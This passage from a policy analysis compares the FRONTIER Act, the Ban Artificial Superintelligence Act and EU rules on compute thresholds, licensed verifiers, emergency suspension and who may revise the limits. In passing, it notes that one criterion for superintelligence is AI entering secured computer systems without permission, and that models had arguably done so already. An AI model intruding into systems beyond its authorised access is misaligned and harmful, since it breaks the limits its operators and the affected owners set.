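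| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a government-licensed verifier continuous access |

The bill joins its size tests with "and", so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but had no revenue would escape the safety plan and the audit. Anthropic's proposal uses "or", which would cover such a company. A firm could not escape the bill's requirements by splitting itself into pieces, because the bill counts affiliates together.

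The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This power would work as a capability trigger, and the only compute figure it needs is the one that defines a "frontier" model. The bill also bars states from setting their own rules on the same subjects.

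The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and discussed the bill as business for the next Congress.

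The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose much stricter restrictions based on compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that wasn't already out, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

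A threshold that works for requiring reports may be far too crude for imposing a pause. By June 2025, more than 30 models had already been trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and most of them were probably no more dangerous than GPT-4. A ban on modifying covered systems could stop a developer from retraining one to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the law made an exception. The end of the pause would also depend on hiring, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

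The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what an AI can do, and descriptions of the threshold vary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes AI that surpasses people across most fields, which is a harder test to meet. Crowell & Moring lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission. AI models had arguably done both by the time Sanders introduced the bill. If either ability alone were enough, the ban might cover models already in use.

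Supporters could reply that the danger justifies a wide margin of error, and that companies would quickly help staff a department whose absence was costing them money. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Still, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, and both versions remained in committee.

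### Changing a rule without passing a new law

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by letting another body revise the numbers. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a delegated power to raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without going through the whole legislative process, though Parliament or the member governments can object.

The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them would relieve companies whose models had become ordinary, but it wouldn't address the main reason to distrust compute as a measure, which is that smaller models are becoming more capable. That problem calls for lower thresholds. The under secretary would have to take gains in efficiency into account, but only Congress could lower a threshold in response.

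The timetable is also slow. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 56-fold in two and a half years. By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have its secretary adjust the threshold every year.

Congress could also keep the final decision for itself. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill reproduced by AGORA (2024), would have required the commerce secretary to recommend a new definition to Congress at least every two years. According to Congress Docket, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let the energy secretary write a new definition to replace 10²⁶, subject to congressional approval. This would keep elected members in control, but every revision could get stuck in the committees that delay ordinary bills.

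Another approach is to put the goal in the law and leave the methods to others. The FRONTIER Act sets one standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers choose and improve their tests. A verifier whose methods become obsolete loses its licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, argues that no law can keep up if it specifies a testing method. The weakness is that benefits and catastrophic risks have no common unit. Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model, and very large developers, who choose their verifier, would have a reason to pick the more lenient one. The licensing rules are supposed to prevent that by checking each verifier's independence.

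Expiry dates force legislators to look at a rule again. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50. The wider draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would have overridden state laws on building AI models for only three years, as Saxena reported. Even three years is long at recent growth rates. An expiry date also favours whoever benefits when Congress does nothing. If Congress is deadlocked, a testing programme ends, and so does an override of state law, which brings the stricter state rules back into force. Expiry is therefore safer for powers that restrain someone than for basic duties such as reporting. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders follow this pattern. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary needs fresh findings to renew it.

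The main objection to all these methods except congressional approval is that they give officials too much discretion. Khan argues that an "adaptive" institution is in practice a discretionary one, and that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Companies also can't plan a year-long training run if the rules may change halfway through. And an official who can lower a threshold at will could use that power to punish a firm the government dislikes, which is a plausible worry given how the Trump administration treated Anthropic in 2026.

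Refusing to delegate power doesn't remove officials' discretion, though. Executive Order 14409 sets no compute figure, and the export controls on Anthropic's Fable relied on a broad power meant for other purposes. A narrow power with published conditions would have left officials less freedom.

Khan's own answer is the procedure that American agencies normally have to follow when they change a binding rule. They must publish a draft, take comments from anyone and give reasons that a court can review. This slows a change by months, but it also puts a company's arguments on the public record, where critics can answer them. A law could also limit what officials may change. For instance, it might let them move a reporting threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ if they publish the test results behind the change, but leave any new power to block or pause models to the legislature. Officials could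 then correct a reporting rule quickly, and their mistakes would cost companies little.

The order in which a law's parts take effect also matters. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal tests and definitions exist, neither set of rules will work in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would not have to publish a safety plan until a year after the bill became law. If its ban on state rules applied from the first day, the duties California imposes on developers could lapse for that year. Congress could prevent this with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
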